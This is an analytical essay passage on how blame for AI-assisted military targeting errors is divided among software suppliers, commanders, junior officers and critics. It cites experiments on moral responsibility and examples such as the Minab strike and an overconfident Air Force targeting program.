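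The inference needs testing, because ordering someone to rob banks is very different from recommending a target in war. An experiment could use the warehouse story and vary how much time the major had, whether the colonel had set a quota, and whether the recommendation came from software or an analyst. If people blamed the major just as much when she had no time to open the folder, she would be a moral crumple zone. There would be a responsibility gap if people blamed both officers less because the advice came from software, but did not blame the developer more.

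Carro and Lagnado also added the developer to some versions. Participants judged the developer to be an important cause of the harm, and its inclusion made them see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. An army could therefore reduce the blame on its own officers after a bad strike by drawing attention to its supplier.

### Who gains from each account

Suppliers benefit when blame falls on data or on people. After Minab, for example, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, though this may also be an accurate description of its contract. Buyers sometimes make this argument for suppliers. According to Air Force Times, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson said this was "not the algorithm's fault", because "we fed it the wrong training data". He was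 right that software cannot be at fault and that people chose the data. But "we" does not identify who was responsible, and a supplier that sells a system whose confidence exceeds its accuracy by 65 percentage points has also made choices.

Commanders can benefit whether the machine or a junior officer is blamed. They can say that they relied on a tool others had tested, or that the tool and the plan were sound and the officer made the mistake. Filler calls the use of software to make violence feel technically authorised a "moral car wash", and warns that senior leaders can claim they didn't know enough while people at the bottom are held accountable. An inquiry can guard against this by asking who set the pace, who chose the threshold and who had seen the error rate, since the answer is rarely a junior officer.

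Credit and blame for AI have been assigned differently. Moore credited the algorithms while the strikes looked like a success, but her former command found no sign of them once reporters asked about al-Rawi. The command may have been honest both times, but if an army can tell when software helped a strike succeed, it should also be able to tell when the software's role needs scrutiny.

Critics have interests too. A death that involves AI attracts more attention than one that involves an old database, and it strengthens the case for regulation. Airwars put a question mark in its headline, but Marijan describes al-Rawi without qualification as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. After Minab, opponents of the administration had reason to stress Hegseth's cuts, and opponents of military AI had reason to stress Maven. Opinio Juris'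 *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats the strike as a sign of a structural problem, in which fast systems turn old intelligence into attacks with less time for verification. That diagnosis is plausible, but it also allows every individual involved to blame the structure.

A self-interested account can still be true, but statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. One example is Central Command's admission that it had no way of knowing whether AI was involved, which exposed the command to the charge of keeping poor records. The finding that its own analysts made no errors deserves less weight because it favors the command, and nobody outside the military has been able to check it.
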